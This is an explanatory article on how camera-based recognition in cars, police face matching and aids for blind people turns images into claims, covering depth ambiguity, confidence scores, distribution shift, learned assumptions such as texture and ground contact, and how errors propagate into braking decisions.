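# Visual recognition in vehicles, policing and aids for blind people: what it assumes about unfamiliar scenes, how it fails and how it is assured

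## How recognition software turns an image into a claim

Visual recognition software takes a camera image and returns a statement about what was in front of the camera. In a car, the statement may be that the lane ahead is clear. In a police system, it may be that a face on CCTV resembles one in a custody photograph. A phone app for blind people may read the dose on a medicine box aloud as 100 mg. Modern systems of all three kinds mostly use neural networks, which are programs trained by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a large set of example pictures. Their statements are closer to educated guesses than to the instrument readings they resemble, because a picture alone does not settle what is in front of the camera. The software fills the gap with assumptions, most of them learned from the examples.

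### One picture, many scenes

A camera loses information about distance when it projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor. A small object nearby can cover the same area of the image as a large one far away. *MonoPRIO* (Davies, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary traffic, using two cars from KITTI, a set of driving pictures recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. One car is 3.45 m long and 16.4 m away, the other is 4.82 m long and 25.1 m away, and the areas they cover in the image differ by less than 2%.

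The geometry fits on one line:

distance = real height × focal length ÷ height in the image

An object's distance equals the focal length times its real height, divided by its height in the image. The software can obtain the focal length and image height, both in pixels, but it cannot measure the real height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that is 60 pixels tall in the image is 25 m away if its real height is 1.5 m, and 30 m away if it is 1.8 m. If it is a 15 cm toy, it is 2.5 m away. The detector that Davies and colleagues extend uses this formula with a height estimated by the network, so overestimating the height by 20% overestimates the distance by 20%.

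Pictures lose other information besides distance, though distance is the easiest loss to demonstrate. Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015), writing about human vision in *Will understanding vision require a wholly empirical paradigm?*, point out that brightness combines the shade of a surface with the light falling on it. Dark cloth in sun and pale cloth in shadow can therefore look identical to a sensor, as they can to an eye. George Berkeley recognised this in the eighteenth century, and it is usually called the "inverse optics" problem (*Perceptual distortions and deceptions*). Infinitely many scenes could produce the same picture, so any viewer, human or machine, has to add information that the picture doesn't contain.

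Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, calls this last step circular, because if seeing requires prior knowledge of the world, it is unclear where the first knowledge came from. Following the psychologist James Gibson, he argues that regularities in the world make images informative. For instance, gravity keeps objects on the ground, so an object's position relative to the horizon gives information about its size. His most useful example is an African fish that emits a weak electric field and senses objects by the distortions they cause. One ratio in the distortion indicates distance almost regardless of an object's size, shape or material. The exception is a perfect metal sphere, which at 3 cm produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm. The fish can still rely on the ratio because there are hardly any metal spheres where it lives.

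Warren disputes the idea that such regularities are just prior knowledge under another name. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for someone judging a product, because on either account the viewer succeeds because certain things are true of the place where it operates, and goes wrong where they aren't.

### From pixels to features

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Single pixels are nearly useless for recognition, because a passing cloud changes all of them even though the street stays the same. The first and largest part of a network therefore converts the grid into *features*, which are lists of numbers that describe patches of the picture. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers tend to respond to things like wheels or eyes. The network learns these features during training rather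 than having engineers write them by hand.

Good features can be reused for different tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) used the frozen features of a large general-purpose vision network to outline objects, estimate depth, and track and discover objects. Other developers build on the DINO family of networks. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) names several leading depth estimators that start from DINO's pretrained weights, as do ten of the eleven depth estimators compared in *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

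Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses, because the models can fail on the same pictures. In that comparison, the pictures on which at least six of the eleven models failed made up 7.3% of the data but accounted for more than a third of the six best models' total error. Common features may partly explain this, but some pictures are also hard to judge. Many of the shared failures show an empty table, with nothing on it to indicate the scale.

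### Four kinds of output

A final stage turns the features into an answer, and the form of the answer depends on the job.

An **object detector** draws boxes on the picture and gives each one a category and a score. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes detection from classification, which assigns a category to an object or a whole picture, and from semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as road or pavement. Vehicles use all of these and pass the results to the software that plans the path and controls the brakes. Police systems that look for weapons or number plates also depend on labelled boxes.

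The second output is a **distance**, for each box or for every pixel. Vehicles need it, especially those that rely on cameras without lidar, a laser rangefinder. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relative depth, which gets order and proportion right, from metric depth, which is in metres. Relative depth is enough to blur the background of a portrait, but braking requires metric depth, which current models still sometimes get wrong. Jiang and colleagues ran 18 evaluations on 4,406 everyday pictures and counted a failure whenever fewer than half the measured pixels had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. The best evaluation still failed on 7.7% of pictures, averaged over seven datasets. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. Jiang and colleagues give the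 example of a bare wall, which can look the same whether the camera is 1 m or 5 m from it. When they compared pictures of the same tabletop with and without objects on it, ten of the eleven models had a lower average scale error with the objects present.

Face recognition software returns a similarity score for two faces. A network converts each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it is trained to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and different ones for pictures of different people. The software then measures how close two embeddings are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In police work, one embedding comes from the probe image, the picture of the unknown person, and the others come from the gallery, the stored faces. The score measures only how similar the embeddings are, so a score of 0.8 does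 not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Two faces count as a "match" when their score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen.

Aids for blind people increasingly depend on the fourth output, a **sentence** from a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. Such a model usually writes one fragment of a word at a time, ranking every fragment in its vocabulary by how well it fits both the picture and the words already written. Once the text reads "the label says 100", the fragment "mg" is therefore likely even if the print is smudged. A stated detail that the image does not support is called a *hallucination*, and the listener usually hears it in the same tone as everything else, with no score attached.

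### What the training pictures cover

In the simplest kind of training, people label a large number of pictures, the network predicts the labels, a formula measures how wrong the predictions are, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. For distance, laser scanners and depth cameras commonly supply the correct answers. Developers then test the network on held-out pictures, which were not used in training. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) states that the classic version of this test assumes training and test pictures come from the same distribution. The *training distribution* is the range of scenes a system learned from and how often each kind appeared. A held-out test shows that the network has not merely memorised its examples, but it can show very little about other kinds of scene because it contains hardly any of them.

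*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when car detectors were moved between countries. One trained on KITTI, a German dataset, scored 11.9% on American data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, while the same design trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3%. The score is average precision, which rewards finding cars and penalises false detections; a detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. These detectors used lidar, which measures depth directly, so the loss of the third dimension in a camera image did not cause the drop. The main cause was the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a 5 m pickup and in Germany a 4 m Volkswagen Golf, and the German-trained detector had learned German sizes. Correcting for average car size alone recovered up to 41.4 points. Because the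 learned sizes were right for Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, testing there could not have revealed the problem.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the scenes a system meets in use and those in its training distribution. An *out-of-distribution input* is a picture of a kind that training hardly covered or did not cover at all. Newer systems handle shifts better than those of 2020. Liu and colleagues describe how early depth models trained indoors failed on roads, and those trained on roads failed indoors, while models trained on tens of millions of varied pictures transfer far more widely. Handling shifts has proved harder when locating objects in three dimensions from one camera. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) moved a detector from cars with the camera 1.51 m above the ground to a robot with the camera at 0.75 m. The detector performed very poorly,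 and the paper concluded that generalising to unseen datasets "remains a big problem" for this task. Performance can fall even on the same road. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues measured significant losses when only the camera arrangement changed, as it does whenever a manufacturer fits its software to another type of vehicle.

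*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix differences in how the scenes look with differences in how the datasets define their labels, so part of a drop in performance can come from the labelling. Averages can also hide a drop. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, one recent depth model had almost identical mean scores on two datasets, 0.926 and 0.927, but failed badly on 0.3% of the pictures in one and 5.5% in the other.

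Since no test covers everything, the maker of a driving system states its *operational design domain*: the roads, weather, speeds and uses for which the system is meant. This domain can easily be wider than the training distribution. It has to specify weather as well as speed, because both stopping distance and recognition depend on the weather. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a driver with a one-second reaction time at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. A car on a wet road must therefore recognise a stop sign from about twice as far away. In their experiments, recognition got worse with distance and was worst in fog and low sun.

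### Scores that must add up to one

A classifier first gives every category on its list a raw score, which can be any number. Most classifiers then turn these scores into shares with the *softmax* function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network whose only categories are cars, bicycles and pedestrians gives a picture raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, in that order.

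| Category | Raw score | *e* to that power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 64.71 | 1 |

(The shares add to 1 before rounding, not 0.99.) People often read 0.84 as "84% sure it is a car". That reading is accurate only if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that labels with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues warn that a network's confidence scores may not be realistic.

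A sofa in the road resembles none of the three categories, so its raw scores might each be three points lower, at 1, −1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the shares are still 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the sofa gets a share of 0.84 for "car". Other raw scores could give a more even split, but the division makes the shares add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so with three categories the largest share can never fall below a third.

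In *closed-set recognition*, the system must choose from a fixed list of answers, even when none is right. In *open-set recognition*, it can also answer "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, show a closed-set network labelling a picture of rocks as a baseball. They also tried rejecting answers when the top label had a low share of the total score, but this worked poorly because only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce low shares.

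Some systems instead use the sigmoid function, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the results need not add up to 1. The car score of 4 then becomes 0.98 and the sofa's 1 becomes 0.73, so some of the difference remains. Detectors often also have a "background" answer for everything that is not on the list. A detector can still give an unknown object a known label or ignore it, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) lists road debris, fallen cargo and temporary construction materials as unknown objects that a car may meet.

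A longer list of categories has not solved the problem. Models trained on huge collections of captioned internet pictures, such as CLIP, recognise an enormous variety of things, but they do it by comparing an image with category names the user types in, so they still choose from a fixed list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six of these classifiers on 50,000 pictures, each shown once with the correct name among the options and once without it. With the cut-off low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right. SigLIP, the only one of the six that used sigmoid scores, did no better than the rest. Adding more and more names made ordinary recognition worse.

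### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A score becomes a claim when it passes a *threshold*, the value above which the system reports a detection or a match. Vassilev and colleagues discarded any stop-sign detection scoring below 0.20. They stress that the right value depends on the job, since a slow warehouse robot can tolerate less certainty than a car at speed. But according to *FindMeIfYouCan*, developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best results on test pictures of the known categories, so unknown objects don't affect the choice.

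The software can make two kinds of error at any threshold. It can report something that is not there (a *false positive*), so that a car brakes for nothing, or miss something that is there (a *false negative*), so that the car does not brake. Raising the threshold for a given model generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Reducing both requires a better model or better pictures.

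What an alert is worth also depends on the *base rate*, how often the thing sought occurs among all the cases examined. The share of alerts that are correct is

(*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real cases that the system detects (one minus the false negative rate) and *f* the share of harmless cases that set it off. Say a system detects 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one case in ten is real, then among 100,000 cases it raises 9,500 correct alerts and 900 false ones, and 91% of its alerts are correct. If one case in a thousand is real, it raises 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, and fewer than 9% are correct. The software and its error rates are the same in both places.

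The formula also applies to laboratory results. The experiment by Miller and colleagues was designed so that half of all trials had no right answer on the list. On a road where unfamiliar objects are rare, a smaller share of the accepted answers would be wrong because the right one was missing from the list, and on a building site the share might be larger. *d* and *f* are measured on a particular set of pictures, so they can also change when the scenes change, and the software's output would not show it.

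## Listing what a system assumes about a scene

A system assumes something about a scene if its answers are reliable only when that thing is true. For example, the distance formula in the previous section assumes a real height for the car, and a classifier with three categories assumes that every object belongs to one of them. Someone judging a product can list many of its assumptions without reading its code.

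### Drawing up the list

A list of a system's assumptions should start with its output format, which leaves out whatever the designers treated as impossible. For example, a detector without an "unknown" label can't report that an object is unknown. If a depth map stores one number per pixel, it can't record the distance to both a window and the garden behind it. Engineers built these assumptions in, so the specification usually shows them. It also helps to ask which quantities the software needs but cannot measure, such as the height of the camera above the road.

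Learned assumptions are harder to find. A network can learn to recognise an object by anything that regularly appears with it in the training pictures, even if nobody intended this. Documentation rarely helps because the developers may not know about the assumption. To find one, testers need pairs of pictures that are as similar as possible, except that the suspected assumption holds in the first and fails in the second. If the system gets only the second picture wrong, it was relying on the assumption. A single strange picture is weak evidence because it is usually strange in several ways.

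These are the assumptions to check first. Any particular product will have others.

| Assumption | How it gets in | Picture that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything belongs to a known class | Engineers fix the list of answers | A sofa in the road |
| The scene resembles the training distribution | Learned from the places and seasons in the training pictures | A familiar animal at a new site |
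| Objects appear in usual places and from usual angles | Learned from photographers' habits | A chair on its back, seen from above |
| Surface texture and background indicate identity | Learned, because in most photographs they do | A cat with an elephant's skin, a cow on a beach |
| Objects stand on the ground, so height in the image indicates distance | An engineer's formula, or learned from road scenes | A pipe sticking out from the back of a lorry |
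| The camera sits where it sat in training | A fixed setting, or learned | The same road from a tilted camera |
| The image is readable | Engineers require an output for every image | The same street in fog, or with dead pixels |
| The question has an answer | Engineers require one answer, and training rewards giving it | A window with a garden behind it |

The rows overlap. For example, a cow on a beach is in an unusual place, in front of an unusual background and outside most training distributions. Separating the rows is still useful because an engineer can remove some of these assumptions by changing the output format, while others require different training pictures or a limit on where the system operates.

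### Known classes

The first assumption fails for the sofa that scores 0.84 for "car", but it can also fail for a class that is on the list. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* draws on Koopman's roughly 30 years of work on self-driving car safety. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. "Pedestrian" was a known class, but the system had learned to recognize only some pedestrians. A useful test set therefore includes people in raincoats and work vests as well as unusual objects.

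Engineers wrote the fixed list, so they can also let a system mark objects that aren't on it as unknown. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) shows two research networks doing this with a frisbee and a bear. The paper gives example pictures and leaves the measurements to earlier papers, so it demonstrates that the approach can work but provides little evidence of how often it does.

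### Texture and background

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment on a learned assumption. The researchers used software that repaints one photograph in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The objects came from 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category. Four convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, classified the same pictures after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

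Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed why a network might learn this. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat, still had the right answer among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they repainted the pictures in the styles of random paintings and trained the same design on those, the figure fell to 10.0%. A network can therefore do well on ordinary photographs by relying on surfaces. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its share of shape answers to 81%, so its design had not forced it to favour surfaces.

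Researchers have since found problems with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures and found poor agreement on the textures, 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also object that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer from their full list of categories, the average network recognised the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. A figure such as 22.1% can therefore be calculated from a minority of the answers. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the false texture from the background raised the shape scores, although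 the shapes had not changed.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two kinds in conflict. They used 800 ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away the surface texture, but only 28% after they cut the pictures into small tiles and shuffled them, which leaves the texture but breaks up the shapes of parts such as ears and wheels. On the shuffled pictures, twenty people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%.

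Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied on local shape and were never biased towards texture. Their pictures were easy, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had recognised with the most confidence, so the percentages may overstate how well the networks perform. Whether the older networks relied on texture or local shape, they used small details more than people do, and better training has reduced that. Including text in the training also seems to help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture towards shape in image models trained this way.

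None of this necessarily applies to a specialised product. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

### New places and odd angles

That row of the table also covers background, which pictures of animals are a good way to study. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera is fixed in place and fires when something moves, so the background at a site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the view. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. With empty pictures left out, the network misidentified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the region was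 the same and the overall mix of species was similar.

Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the error rate substantially, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. The scenery behind the animal was probably only part of the problem, because new sites also differ in lighting, camera angle and sometimes camera type.

Their paper also reports that a commercial recognition service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels were about water, the beach and the absence of people, and none was for an animal.

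Much larger models still have this problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for CLIP, a model trained on captioned internet pictures, after developers had adapted it to wildlife photographs from Africa. It correctly identified 84.77% of animals in African pictures but only 16.17% in American ones. The drop is far bigger than in the 2018 study, but it is harder to attribute to scenery because Africa and America also have different species. Santamaria and colleagues improved the results by adding written descriptions of the animals, which vary less from place to place than pictures do. They also cite evidence that CLIP tends to generalise less well after developers fine-tune it on a narrow set of pictures. A buyer of a product built on a large general model should therefore ask which pictures were used in the last round of training, because that round can reintroduce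 the old assumption.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested how far recognition systems depend on photographers' habits. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. The researchers paid workers to pose objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random, and collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. When they tested leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds also in ImageNet, performance dropped by 40–45%. Those 113 kinds are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet category, so the choice of objects does not explain the drop.

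ObjectNet is now a historical result, and its percentage is not a reliable description of current models. Recent evidence on unusual angles is limited. *Zero-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation for Visual Perception in Lower-Limb Prostheses* (2026) discusses depth models for cameras worn on an artificial leg, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, and describes their robustness at such viewpoints as largely unexplored. Good scores on standard test pictures are no substitute for testing at these viewpoints, because few of those pictures are taken from knee height.

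Engineers can also write assumptions about place into a system. The assumption that pedestrians cross at crossings contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which the next section covers.

### Standing on the ground

A camera can estimate distance without knowing the size of an object, provided that the object stands on flat ground and the camera's height is known:

distance = camera height × focal length ÷ distance of the contact point below the horizon in the image

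The last distance is in pixels. With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car whose tyres meet the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 25 m away. A pipe that sticks out from the back of a lorry, 1 m above the road and 10 m from the camera, appears 50 pixels below the horizon, so the formula gives a distance of 30 m. In general, the estimate is too long by a factor of *c* ÷ (*c* − *g*), where *c* is the height of the camera and *g* is the gap between the road and the bottom of the object.

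A network can learn this rule without anyone programming it. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, examined MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI road pictures. They cut cars out of some pictures and pasted them into others as if the cars were up to three times further away than before. In one set, both the car's size and its position in the image changed with distance, as they would in reality. In the other two sets, only one of these changed. When only position changed, MonoDepth still estimated the distance, though slightly too high and with more variation, but when only size changed, its estimate stayed the same.

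Ignoring size lets a system judge the distance of an object it has never seen. MonoDepth did so for two triangles pasted onto the road, one plain black and the other with the texture of a car. But it missed a pasted fridge and a pasted dog, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. When van Dijk and de Croon added a shadow under each, the network detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and the network had apparently learned that obstacles have one, which no engineer would have written down as a requirement.

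MonoDepth had also partly learned how its camera was mounted. When the horizon moved in the picture, the network's depth map moved by only 60–70% of the true amount, so tilting the camera changed its estimates of the distances to obstacles. These results come from one network and one dataset, as van Dijk and de Croon acknowledge.

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested something similar on eleven vision-language models. Each model was asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, a question that guessing would get right 50% of the time. In some pictures the closer object was also larger and lower in the image, as it often is. In others, its size or position suggested the wrong answer.

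| Share of correct answers (%) | Computer-generated: cues agree | Size misleads | Position misleads | Photographs: cues agree | Size misleads | Position misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

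Accuracy fell less on the photographs because natural conflicts are milder than constructed ones. Larger models were not reliably better, and a model with extra training in spatial reasoning had the same weakness. Ordinary pictures easily explain the models' habit of judging lower or larger objects to be closer. In Zou and Marttinen's collection of photographs, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger was closer in only 58.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in size. Position also misled most of the models more than size did.

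More surprisingly, the models' internal numbers contained the right information. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier to read the order of the objects from those numbers in Qwen3-VL-8B. On the computer-generated pictures with misleading positions, the classifier was right 99.0% of the time, while the model's answers were right 42.8% of the time. Strengthening that internal signal, without telling the model which object was closer, raised the accuracy of its answers to 71.4%. The same treatment made the two Gemma models worse on photographs, so it isn't yet a general repair. The findings suggest that a sharper camera would not fix the problem. Zou and Marttinen name models whose internals outsiders can inspect, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

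### Readable images and answerable questions

A segmentation network labels every pixel, whether or not the pixel shows anything useful. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to street pictures and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. One of their networks scored 75.8 out of 100 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the densest. Accuracy fell gradually, and the output was a complete, tidy map of the street at every fog level.

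They also simulated sensor failure by covering part of the picture with a white box. Their software for spotting such faults was unreliable when the box covered less than about 0.7% of the image. In a picture of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is a square of about 118 pixels a side, which, with the focal length used above, is large enough to hide an entire adult 15 m away.

When a picture is unclear, a vision-language model can rely on the accompanying text, and often it should, since a clear sentence can be better evidence than a blurred photograph. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested whether six models balanced the two correctly by giving them slightly different cues to the same quantity, one in the picture and one in the text. All six gave the picture more weight when it deserved more. Their average weights for the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while an ideal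 observer's would have ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, so at least one model almost ignored the picture. In a second experiment, the pictures showed objects in the wrong colours. The models reported the colour actually shown in 64–79% of the clear pictures, so they usually followed the image, but they failed often enough to matter to anyone who cannot check the answer. Naming an object that has a typical colour made a correct report slightly less likely.

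The last assumption in the table is that the question has exactly one answer. A pixel showing a window has two correct depths, that of the pane and that of whatever is behind it, but a standard depth model can give only one. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, examined this assumption with 3,161 photographs of glass. They picked two points in each photograph and asked which was closer, once for the glass and once for the background. In 1,378 photographs the two answers were opposite, so a single depth map could be right about both layers in at most 56.4% of the 3,161.

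Leading models differed in whether they gave the distance to the glass or to what was behind it, and some switched when Xu and colleagues filtered the input to emphasise edges. The training labels are a likely reason for the difference between models. Ultrasound can return the distance to the glass, while lidar may pass through it, so the correct answer depends on which sensor supplied the labels. Two depth models can therefore disagree about a glass door without either being wrong, but a robot or a blind pedestrian still needs the door to be detected.

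Other systems make similar assumptions. A face search may assume that the person sought is in the gallery, and an aid for blind people may assume that the user's photograph shows what they are asking about, which it sometimes does not. Both cases have their own sections.

### Levels of unfamiliar input

Engineers call situations in which these assumptions fail *corner cases* or *edge cases*, and have traditionally sorted them by how much of the scene is unusual. At the pixel level, glare or dead pixels make the sensor produce incorrect values. At the object level, something new, such as an unfamiliar animal, appears in an otherwise normal scene. At the domain level, a change such as rain or a move to a foreign city affects the whole picture. The last category, combinations, covers familiar elements in an unfamiliar arrangement.

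Koopman gives a good example of familiar objects in combination. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set includes, but the pole is fixed in the ground only in the first.

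Schmidt and colleagues object that this sorting depends on what humans find odd. One earlier scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. They propose instead that a picture with its correct label is a corner case if the probability of the pair under the training data is close to zero. They distinguish *semantic* corner cases, where something new appears in part of a familiar-looking picture, from *co-variate* ones, where the appearance of the whole picture changes but its contents stay familiar. The first kind covers the object level, and the second covers the pixel and domain levels. Combinations can fall under either or both, depending on how sensitive the network is to where things are.

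The same picture can therefore be a corner case for one product and routine for another, and it stops being a corner case once the developers train on enough similar pictures. This definition is more useful to a buyer than a list of strange events because it directs attention to the product's data. However, it depends on the probability of a picture, which nobody knows and software has to estimate. A familiar scene can also be dangerous, as when a child hidden behind a parked car runs out. Schmidt and colleagues treat such cases separately because the missing information is not in the image.

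Koopman's definition is similar, but he adds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. That goes too far, because it rules out failures that happen despite plenty of relevant training, and Koopman himself reports that retraining on a known problem does not always work.

Levels also need testing together. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to pictures of unexpected obstacles on roads. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, one network wrongly flagged 26.1% of the other pixels in clear air and 45.4% in the lightest fog. The second network's rate fell from 16.8% to 16.0%. Separate tests of obstacles in clear weather and ordinary streets in fog would not have revealed that difference.

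People can also break an assumption deliberately, by altering a scene so that software misreads it while a human notices little. The list also helps here, because it shows where a system depends on something an outsider can change. These altered scenes need their own tests because they rarely arise by chance.

### Is seeing without assumptions possible?

People also make assumptions when they look at a scene, so one could object that listing a machine's assumptions is no criticism of it. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) describes how people judge depth in a still scene from cues such as relative size, height in the view and shadows. Van Dijk and de Croon cite experiments in which people used the same rule as MonoDepth, judging distance by how far an object lay below eye level.

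But people apply the rule more flexibly. In one of those experiments the background looked like a ceiling, and people judged the lower objects to be further away, which is correct for things that hang from a ceiling. People also get depth cues from having two eyes and from moving their heads, which makes near things shift more than far ones. If one cue leads them to a wrong guess, another may contradict it. A system that works from single pictures can't check its guesses against either of these extra cues.

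The usual reply to the objection is that a system can rely on assumptions as long as its makers can state, test and bound them. This reply works better for some assumptions than for others.

Assumptions built into the output format are easy to state. Learned assumptions are found only when someone thinks to test the right picture, and van Dijk and de Croon would have missed the one about shadows if they had pasted in only cars. Tests can also mislead. The texture experiment influenced the field for years before others showed how much its scores depended on how the pictures were made. A maker's claim to have tested an assumption is therefore worth little unless others can see the pictures used.

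Bounding the error from an assumption works best where there is a formula for it. If nothing on a site hangs more than 30 cm above the ground, a camera mounted 1.5 m up that assumes objects rest on the ground will overestimate distances by at most 25%, provided the ground is flat and the camera is level. That might be acceptable in a warehouse where someone can enforce the 30 cm limit. Errors from learned assumptions can't be bounded this way. LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B was right 7.4% of the time on one set of pictures with misleading positions and 46.5% on another, and these results don't put a limit on how well or badly it will do on a third.

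So the reply holds for a system in a controlled place but is much weaker on a public road. A maker can require a level camera and a clean lens, and can keep the vehicle off the road in fog, but it cannot ensure that every object in the road belongs to a known class. That assumption will sometimes be false, and safety then depends on how the vehicle responds.

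## Judging how a vehicle handles what it does not recognise

A car can avoid a sofa in the road without identifying it as a sofa. It has to detect a solid object, work out how far away it is and whether it is moving, and brake or steer on that information alone. Mislabelling the sofa may do no harm in a car that works this way, but in other designs the error affects every later step, so a buyer needs to know how the vehicle uses the labels it assigns.

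### From detection to braking

Most automated vehicles divide the work into steps. *Detection* finds objects in the latest sensor data and usually labels them. *Tracking* links each detection to earlier ones, so that a pedestrian in one frame and a pedestrian slightly further left in the next are treated as the same person moving. *Prediction* estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking.

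The simplest prediction is

future position = present position + velocity × time

The software usually estimates an object's velocity by tracking it, because a single sighting gives only a position. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 m in three seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. If the software loses her track and treats her as stationary, its prediction of her position three seconds later will be wrong by 4.2 m, even if its estimate of her current position is accurate to the centimetre.

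Small errors can also grow from one step to the next. Suppose the estimated distance to a parked van is 0.5 m too long in one frame and correct in the next, a tenth of a second later. The van then seems to approach at 5 m/s, and the car may brake for it. Trackers therefore average over several frames, which removes most false movements but delays the response to real ones, such as a child starting to run.

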